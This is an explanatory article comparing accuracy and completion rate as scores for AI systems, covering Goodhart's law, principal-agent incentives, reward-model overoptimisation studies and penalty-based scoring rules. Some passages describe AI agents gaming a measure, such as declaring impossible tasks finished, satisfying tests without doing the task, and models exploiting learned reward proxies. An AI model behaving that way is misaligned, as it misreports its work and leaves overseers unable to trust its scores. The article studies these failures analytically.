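# Accuracy and completion rate as performance metrics for AI systems, and what each causes to be optimised

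## What completion rate and accuracy each count

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's completion rate on a set of questions or tasks is the share for which it delivers an answer or declares the work finished, right or wrong. Its accuracy is the share it gets right, though not everyone who reports accuracy uses the same denominator. The two scores can rank the same systems in opposite orders, and developers use such scores to decide how to build a model and which version to release.

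Much of the vocabulary is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for when a classifier should reject a case rather than risk an error, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who in 2010 described the trade-off between how many cases a system accepts and how often it errs on those it accepts.

### The basic measures

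For each question, the system answers correctly, answers wrongly, or abstains, meaning it declines to answer, for example with "I don't know". All the measures below come from counting these outcomes and choosing what to divide by.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, System A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. System B answers 70, gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

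| Measure | Calculation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 70% |
| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all questions | 0% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 60% | 58% |
| Accuracy on attempts | correct ÷ answered | 60% | 83% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 12% |

In question answering, coverage and completion rate are the same thing. A therefore leads on completion rate, 100% to 70%, and also on overall accuracy, 60% to 58%. B leads on accuracy on attempted questions, 83% to 60%, and makes 12 errors to A's 40. The choice between them depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a blank, which the table doesn't show. Someone filling in a pub quiz would choose A, while a pharmacist checking doses would probably choose B and look up the 30 answers it leaves blank.

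People use "accuracy" for both the third row and the fourth, which causes most of the confusion. The two are related, because overall accuracy equals coverage times accuracy on attempts. For B that is 0.70 × 0.83, or 0.58. A system can therefore raise its overall accuracy by answering more accurately or just by answering more questions.

Suppose B stops abstaining and guesses on its 30 blanks, and that one guess in ten is right. It gains three correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Its overall accuracy rises from 58% to 61%, which now beats A, while its errors go from 12 to 39. Under overall accuracy an extra attempt can never lower the score, because a blank already counts as a failure. Accuracy on attempts behaves differently. B's falls from 83% to 61%, since an extra answer helps that figure only if it is more likely to be right than the answers the system has already given. (Some tests deduct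 points for wrong answers, which changes the sums again.)

"Error rate" is similarly ambiguous. Dividing B's 12 errors by all 100 questions gives 12%, but dividing them by the 70 it answered gives 17%. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (2024), a paper on systems that answer questions about images, uses the second calculation and calls the result risk. The two figures are the same for A, as they are for any system that never abstains.

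*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, calls accuracy on attempts "reliable accuracy". It also lists "abstention accuracy", a different measure that gives credit both for correct answers and for declining questions that human labellers think the system should decline. If ten of the 100 questions had no answer and B declined all ten, its abstention accuracy would be 68%, while A's would stay at 60%. The survey recommends reporting several measures together because no single one captures every aspect of performance.

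### Two OpenAI models on the same test

A published case that uses the SimpleQA test closely follows the invented one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions with a single answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). To make the test hard, the question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Low scores on SimpleQA therefore do not mean that a model gets most everyday questions wrong.

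A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One of the paper's examples asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the men's 2022 World Cup game. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, however unsure it sounds. A reply that tells the user to look it up on the internet counts as not attempted, even though it doesn't say "I don't know".

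Whether a reply counts as an abstention on SimpleQA therefore depends on how the grader reads it. Moon (2026) makes this point about the same grading template in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* and measures how much the choice of grader matters. On 240 randomly chosen replies from small open models, a language model using the template agreed with Moon's checked labels 97.1% of the time. A fixed rule that searched for matching answers and stock phrases of abstention agreed 83.8% of the time. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies themselves and found only two disagreements, so the SimpleQA counts seem reliable enough, at least when the grader is a language model.

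OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares gpt-5-thinking-mini with the older o4-mini, two 2025 models that are now far behind current ones. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older one abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong.

The overall accuracy of o4-mini is two points higher than that of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. Dividing the correct answers by the attempts, which OpenAI's table does not do, gives about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 out of 48) and 24% for o4-mini (24 out of 99). Although gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted fewer questions, more than half of its answers were wrong.

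Each model chose which questions to answer, and a model that skips the hard ones is graded on an easier set. Accuracy on attempts of 46% against 24% therefore cannot show that the newer model knew twice as much. A fair comparison of knowledge requires both models to answer every question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison, asking the questions first in the ordinary way and then with an instruction never to abstain.

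| Run | Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |
| | o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
| Kalai and colleagues, ordinary questions | GPT-5-mini | 63.2% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 43% |
| | o4-mini | 2.6% | 20.6% | 76.8% | 21% |
| Kalai and colleagues, told to answer everything | GPT-5-mini | 1.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% | 22% |
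| | o4-mini | 0.4% | 20.2% | 79.3% | 20% |

They call the newer model GPT-5-mini. Its figures differed by several points between OpenAI's run and the ordinary rerun, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. In that rerun, o4-mini again had the higher overall accuracy, by more than chance would explain. When both models had to answer every question, GPT-5-mini led instead, 21.8% to 20.2%. The two models had about the same factual knowledge, and o4-mini led in the ordinary run because it attempted more answers.

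*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes results for the same two models on one of a set of Google benchmarks, which asks 2,104 factual questions that models must answer from memory. It reports overall accuracy, accuracy on attempted questions and the abstention rate (its "hedging rate"). GPT-5 mini abstained on 67.6% of the questions and o4-mini on 10.5%. o4-mini had the higher overall accuracy, 20.4% to 16.0%, but GPT-5 mini was much more accurate on the questions it attempted, 49.6% to 22.9%. Among the 15 models in the table, GPT-5 mini ranks 14th by overall accuracy and seventh by accuracy on attempted questions.

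The two measures sometimes agree. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both in that table, answering 76.4% of all questions correctly and declining only 1.4%. A large enough gap in knowledge shows up whichever denominator is used. The ranking depends on the measure when models know about as much as each other but differ in how readily they answer, which is common among competing models.

The Google paper's benchmark for questions about images also has a "coverage" score, but this measures whether a reply includes the essential facts, not how many questions the model attempted.

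### When the system is an agent

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, a browser or a command line. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that lets the model act. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file. The harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until something stops it. The outcome may be a repaired program or a booked flight, and there is often no reference answer to compare it with.

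"Task completed" can mean that the run ended without crashing, that the agent declared itself done, or that somebody checked the result and found it correct. An agent asked to fix a spreadsheet can save the file, stop normally and leave the totals wrong, and still have completed the task by the first two meanings.

Zhang and colleagues measured the first meaning separately. Their "valid completion rate" is the share of runs that end normally and leave something an evaluator can score, correct or not. They ran the model Kimi K2.7 under four harnesses on ClawMark, a benchmark of 100 simulated workflows that each span several days, with 400 attempts per harness. Every attempt under Codex CLI ended normally, but the mean score was 11.96 out of 100, one of the lowest of the four. Under OpenCode, 88% of attempts ended normally and the mean score was 70.36. Under DeepAgents, only 53.25% ended normally,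 yet the mean score was 58.65, with nearly a third of it coming from runs that broke off after doing some useful work.

That is an extreme case, from one model on one benchmark. The gap is more ordinary on VitaBench, another of the six benchmarks, where agents handle simulated service requests. Almost every run ended normally, but mean scores across the models and harnesses were only about 23 to 51 out of 100.

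Robotics offers a cleaner test of the second meaning, the agent's own declaration. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or handing them from one arm to the other, with three attempts at each. An agent ends an attempt by calling the command "done". A program then checks the physical outcome without ever showing the agent the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest system tested, called "done" in 72 of 75 attempts (96%) and succeeded in 55 (73.3%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running on the benchmark's own harness, called "done" in 84% of attempts and succeeded in 49.3%.

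Part of that gap comes from runs in which the agent called "done" to report that its attempt had failed. GPT-6 Astra reported failure in 15 of its 72 calls, correctly in all but one case, and claimed success in the other 57. Its completion rate is 96% if every "done" counts and 76% if only claims of success do. An honest report of failure is the closest an agent comes to saying "I don't know", but a count of finished runs doesn't distinguish it from success.

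Scores based on correctness can also hide the difference between errors and abstentions. SWE-bench, a widely used test built from 2,294 real software problems, gives an agent credit only for a working repair. As Kalai and colleagues point out, it does not distinguish a wrong repair from a response that indicates uncertainty. Its pass rate is therefore a measure of overall accuracy, which equals coverage multiplied by accuracy on attempts.

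People want useful, reliable work from all these systems. This goal is hard to measure, so a score stands in for it as a proxy. The proxy becomes a target when developers choose training data, designs and algorithms to raise the score.

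## Why optimising a measure pulls it away from its goal

When people start basing decisions on a measure, it tends to become a worse guide to what they care about. Writers in several fields described this problem in the 1970s. Steven Kerr's 1975 management essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" collected cases such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward professors for their publications.

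In the same year, the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a regular statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had set targets for particular measures of the money supply because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. In a recollection reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart writes that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had targeted, and that the line was a humorous throwaway. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes similar evidence from a range of developed economies. In each country, the targeted money measure had a different relationship to the wider economy than the untargeted measures did.

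In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1979) argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples is an employment office. When managers rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When managers counted successes instead, rating staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the applicants who most needed help.

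People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the modern version to Keith Hoskin, who was writing in 1996. Taken literally, the law is too strong, since many measures remain useful after they become targets. How badly a measure fails depends on what breaks its link with the goal and on how hard people optimise it.

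### Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once. In the examples below, the goal is correct work and the measure is completion rate.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a company tries out many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest completion rate. The winner is probably more competent than average, but it probably also had an easy run of tasks, or declares work finished more readily than the others. If the measure equals the goal plus independent error, and both follow normal distributions, the expected lead in the goal is the measured lead multiplied by

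Var(goal) ÷ (Var(goal) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, an agent that scores 20 points above average on the measure can be expected to be only 10 points above average on the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four, because a higher score still predicts better work, though the expected improvement is smaller than the difference in scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest form to beat, since someone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it.

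In the extremal variant, strong selection pushes a measure into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. Among agents that complete between 50% and 80% of their tasks, those with higher rates may well be more competent. But if a tenth of the tasks are impossible because a necessary file is missing, competence alone can take an agent only to 90%. Any agent that scores above 90% has reported impossible tasks as finished, so a higher completion rate in that range is a bad sign.

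Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a measure in a way that bypasses the goal. Completion and correct work often rise together because competence raises both. A developer who tells a model always to answer raises completion without making the model more competent. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, its completion rate rose by about 60 points and its overall accuracy by only about six.

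The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims. A contractor whose bonus depends on completion rate can turn down hard jobs or split one easy job into five. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. AI agents that satisfy a test without doing the task produce much the same result, whether or not they intend it.

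### How rewarding volume reduces quality

A measure can mislead whoever reads it, and rewarding it can also reduce the amount of good work. The standard explanation comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides limited attention among several activities, only some of which the employer can measure. If a factory can easily count output but struggles to judge quality, paying by the piece may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality.

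In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each activity, and effort has a private cost. The employer sees a noisy signal of the measurable activity and pays a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of the signal. The worker adds effort to an activity until the pay for a little more effort equals its cost. If an hour costs the worker the same in every activity, the worker will put every hour into whichever pays best, so an employer who pays for volume but cannot pay for care will get no care.

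Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a home renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. The model assumes that a job done with no care is worthless, however quick, and that the builder will happily work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Under a fixed fee, the builder works those hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for some of each. Under any bonus for speed, the builder spends all the hours on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of risky pay.

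A fixed fee is the extreme answer. For less extreme cases, such as teachers whose pupils sit tests of basic skills but not of higher-order thinking, the model gives a best rate of pay. If risk plays no part, it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The fraction, calculated from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a finished task is worth $10, a unit of checking is worth $8, and each extra task displaces half a unit of checking. The employer should then pay $6 a task ($10 minus half of $8). If each extra task displaces one and a half units, the result is minus $2, and the employer would do better to discourage volume.

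This argument depends on the two activities competing. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the fraction would be negative and the employer should pay more than $10. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully too. Another of their remedies is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person under strong incentives and the rest to someone else under weak ones.

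The economic model applies only partly to AI. A language model has a limited number of steps or amount of computing time, and rewarding only finished tasks favours versions that use none of it for checking. But unlike a worker, a language model earns no wage and has no hours of voluntary effort that a developer can direct by asking.

### Eight hours, checked or unchecked

Suppose a worker has eight hours and a long queue of tasks. An unchecked task takes one hour and is done correctly 60% of the time. Checking adds an hour and raises that to 95%.

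| Average result of the day | Eight unchecked tasks | Four checked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 8 | 4 |
| Correct | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Wrong | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct minus wrong | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Counting completions makes the hasty day look twice as good. A manager who notices the errors might count correct results instead, which is a better measure, but the hasty day still scores higher, 4.8 to 3.8. The ranking reverses only when wrong results count against the score. If each wrong result cancels out a correct one, the careful day scores more than twice as high as the hasty one.

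An hour spent checking a result raises its chance of being correct by 35 percentage points, while an hour spent on a new task has a 60% chance of producing a correct result, so anyone counting only correct results should skip the check. If each error loses a point, the check is worth 0.70 points, because it both adds correct results and removes wrong ones, while the new task is worth only 0.20 (0.60 minus 0.40). The two uses of the hour break even at a penalty of one third of a point per error. That is a fairly low penalty, since most people would give up more than a third of the value of a correct invoice to avoid a wrong one.

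The conflict also depends on the long queue. If there were only four tasks to do, the spare hours would have no other use, so checking would earn the higher score under any measure that counts correct results. Faster checking would also reduce the conflict, because a careful worker who could finish slightly more than five tasks in the day would match the hasty one on correct results alone.

### Experiments with learned rewards

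AI researchers can raise the pressure on a measure in small steps while separately tracking how well the goal is met, which employers can rarely do. The researchers' usual proxy is a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Developers use its scores to train language models, often by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

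Human judgements are expensive, so in their 2022 experiments Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and measured how the gold score changed.

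They applied the pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite, so a larger n means more pressure. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the distribution of responses had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With *d* as its square root and *R* as the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted were:

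- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

(This α is unrelated to the rate of pay above.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. The reinforcement-learning curve also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

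Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline began later. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but cannot make it fall. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They did not expect to see the adversarial variant, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

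These models were small by today's standards, and a reward model supplied the judgements in place of people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline, so length does not fully explain it.

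Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found this effect with a newer kind of reward. They trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge not used in training graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the training judge were merely too generous by a constant amount, the two scores could not have moved in opposite directions. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out a third to a half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to between 16 and 18 points.

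The more a proxy's makers know about the goal, the further they can optimise the proxy before it leads them away from that goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best score by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy, but it also flattens quickly. They conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that any faster growth risks over-optimisation. They worked by selecting and reweighting existing responses, and have not yet tested the rule by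 training a language model.

It is less clear whether more capable systems make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found about the same over-optimisation in both. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites other work in which the gap between proxy and goal grew with the capability of the optimiser. It also cites a 2025 paper by Wolf and colleagues in which the problem persisted even when developers repeated the whole cycle of feedback and training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that such studies use different tasks, evaluators and measures, so they support shared mechanisms of failure but not a universal law. That seems right. The rise and fall has appeared often enough to expect it, but one study's curve is not a reliable guide to where the peak will be in another system.

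### When a proxy does little harm

All these curves rise at first. Under weak pressure, such as picking the best of a few responses, a decent proxy improves the real result, and someone who stops before the peak avoids the decline. The peak is hard to locate, though, because the proxy's score doesn't show where it is. Yang and colleagues could see it only because they used a second judge.

The distribution of the errors matters too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from large errors, and among those scores the measure and the goal are negatively correlated.

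A good correlation on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and the proxy ranks them correctly. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4, but the proxy scores it highest. A spot check would probably miss it, but strong optimisation would make it the usual output. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that performance depends on how faithful the proxy is among the best responses, not on average.

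Strong optimisation pressure is safe if the measure stays tied to the goal across everything the system can do, but for most work no such measure exists. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result: except in trivial cases, the proxy and the true reward must rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

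In some narrow tasks, the measure nearly matches the goal. If an agent has to factor a large number, a program can check the answer by multiplying the factors, and a completion rate based on that check is also an accuracy rate. The check still has to be complete, because one that only multiplied the factors would accept the number itself times 1.

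## How a scoring rule decides when guessing pays

On most questions, an AI system can't check its answer before giving it, as a program that factors numbers can. It has only some degree of confidence, and must either answer or abstain. Which choice scores better depends on how many points the test deducts for an error.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty. If a system's answer has probability p of being right, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. On average, answering earns

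p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays only when this average is positive. Rearranging gives

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. The last column of the table applies each penalty to an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

| Error penalty (L) | Confidence threshold (t) | Average points for a 70% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 |
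| 3 | 75% | −0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.5 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

As the penalty for a wrong answer increases, the confidence threshold above which guessing improves the expected score rises quickly at first and then slowly. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold from zero to 50%, but raising it from 90% to 99% requires increasing the penalty from 9 to 99.

### Why guessing always pays under plain accuracy

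Overall accuracy is the case L = 0. The threshold is then zero, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues prove this as Observation 1, for a grader that gives every response either 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. The test-taker doesn't know which response is right but has some beliefs about it. Since one of a finite number of responses must be right, at least one has a probability above zero. That response scores more than zero on average, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes.

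Someone who doesn't know a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. A guess therefore scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues call guessing a dominant strategy because it can score higher than abstaining and never scores lower. OpenAI adds that the argument also applies to systems that can search for information, because guessing still raises expected accuracy whenever the search fails.

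The proof identifies the strategy that maximises the score. It doesn't show that any particular model follows that strategy. Whether a model does depends on how developers use the score.

### Penalties applied to Systems A and B

In the earlier test of 100 questions, System A got 60 right and 40 wrong, while System B got 58 right, got 12 wrong and abstained on 30. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses L points, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 58 − 12L. A has two more correct answers than B but 28 more errors, so B scores higher once L exceeds 2/28, or about 0.07. B is therefore the better choice if an error does at least a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

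| Error penalty (L) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 55 |
| 1 | 20 | 46 |
| 3 | −60 | 22 |
| 9 | −300 | −50 |

With L = 1, the net score as a share of all questions is 20% for A and 46% for B. With L = 9, both systems score below 0, which is what a system would get by declining every question. B's 70 answers were right 83% of the time on average, but some were probably much more likely to be right than others. If B could identify those with more than a 90% chance of being right and give only those, it could expect a positive score even at this penalty.

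### Paying for abstentions instead

A test can also give credit for abstaining and deduct nothing for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention t points and an error 0. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p points on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p is greater than t.

Kalai and colleagues show that this is the same scheme on a different scale. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t keeps a correct answer at 1, moves an abstention to 0, and moves an error to −t/(1 − t), which equals −L. A credit of 0.75 matches a penalty of 3. With that credit, B earns 58 points for its correct answers and 22.5 for its abstentions, or 80.5 in all. Subtracting 75 (0.75 for each of 100 questions) and dividing by 0.25 gives 22, the same as B's score in the table above. The rescaling changes neither the ranking of systems nor the best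 decision on any question.

Kalai and colleagues used credits in their experiments, which they consider easier to understand. In a small comparison, models appeared to perform similarly under either description.

### Correction for guessing in exams

Examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did. On a multiple-choice question with m options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/m. To make the average score from blind guessing zero, the examiner deducts 1/(m − 1) points for each error. With five options, the penalty is a quarter of a point. A blind guesser averages four wrong answers for each right one, so the penalties cancel the point gained. With two options, the penalty is a full point. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, traces the two-option version, right answers minus wrong ones, to 1920.

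Such penalties have been common. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* describes a Dutch medical test that deducted between a quarter of a point and a full point, depending on the number of options. OpenAI's examples include several Indian entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions and earlier versions of the SAT, the US college admissions test.

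Putting L = 1/(m − 1) into the threshold formula gives t = 1/m, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. With this correction, blind guessing gains nothing on average, but informed guessing still raises the expected score. A student who can rule out one of five options has a 1 in 4 chance of guessing correctly from the rest, and gains 1/16 of a point on average by doing so. The review's main criticism is that the correction assumes students either know the answer or guess blindly, when many have partial knowledge.

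A larger deduction for wrong answers raises the confidence a student needs before answering. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* includes a scheme that deducts a full point for each error on five-option questions. Under this scheme, a blind guess loses 0.6 points on average, and a student should answer only when more than 50% sure.

The exam formula is of little use for open questions, which are the kind people usually ask AI systems. If a question asks for someone's birthday, there are 365 possible answers, so the formula would deduct only 1/364 of a point for a wrong one. The penalty for such questions has to be based on the harm a wrong answer does.

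### Chow's rule

Engineers who built early character-reading machines started by considering that harm. Chow (1957) treated recognition as statistical inference and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A rejection is an abstention, in which the machine declines to identify the character. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule that Chow derived. The machine finds the most likely class and rejects the case if that class's probability is below a threshold, which depends on the relative weights of errors and rejections.

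In the usual modern version, the penalty is 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it should answer only when p is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system needn't know p exactly above that threshold, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

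A threshold of 80% is also what an error penalty of 4 produces. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, gives separate costs to correct answers, rejections and errors, and any such set of costs can be turned into a penalty:

L = (cost of error − cost of abstaining) ÷ (cost of abstaining − cost of correct answer).

Here that is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The costs can vary by question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by case, so each case has its own threshold.

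Hellman and Raviv also derive a limit on how many cases the rule can reject. Every rejected case has more than a 1 − t chance of being an error, so a system that would get a share e of all cases wrong if forced to answer rejects at most e/(1 − t) of all cases. If that error rate is 5%, the system would reject at most 20% of cases at a threshold of 75%, and at most 50% at a threshold of 90%.

All of this assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when a system estimates them inexactly from data. Suppose L = 3 and a system is 80% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. Its expected score, based on that confidence, is a gain of 0.2 points per answer, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. The penalty makes abstaining the better choice, but it does not give the system the accurate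 probabilities it needs to recognise this.

### Asking for a probability

A threshold shows only whether a system's confidence is above or below a certain level. A test can instead require the system to state a probability, as weather forecasters do. In 1950 Brier proposed a way to score such forecasts. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

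Suppose a system believes that its answer has a 70% chance of being right. It can state that figure or a different one.

| Stated probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest statement has the lowest average. This holds for any belief, because if the true probability is p and the system states q, the average score is

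(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The system's statement affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when honest reporting gives the best expected score.

The score must square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Without squaring, a system that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the test would reward exaggeration.

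Brier's rule needs a change before it suits question answering, because a language model produces the answer it is rating, whereas a forecaster has no control over the weather. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate.

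One remedy is to give a point for a correct answer and then subtract the Brier score. A system that honestly states its confidence p earns p² on average under this rule, so it does best to give its most likely answer and state its true confidence. If a test tried every credit for abstaining from 0 to 1, and the system answered whenever its stated probability was higher than the credit, its average result would be half a point plus half its combined score. Scoring a single stated probability this way is therefore equivalent to testing the system at every threshold.

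A stated probability also lets users apply their own thresholds. Someone for whom L is 1 can accept a 70% answer, while someone for whom L is 3 should ignore it. However, Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding doubtful answers may be better in many applications, since some users disregard warnings of low confidence.

### What exams showed about cautious test-takers

The thresholds above maximise a test-taker's expected score, but people often abstain more than that. Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave participants 20 history questions adapted from SAT practice tests. All of them earned 50 cents a point on one randomly chosen part of the experiment, which could be this test. Without a penalty, all but one participant answered every question. When wrong answers lost a quarter of a point, men skipped an average of 1.57 questions and women 2.84, even though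 a random guess would still have gained 1/16 of a point on average.

Baldiga later made everyone answer the same questions and say how likely each answer was to be right. Men and women were about equally confident, so confidence didn't explain the gap in how often they skipped questions. According to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, attitudes to risk explained less than half of it. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly lower.

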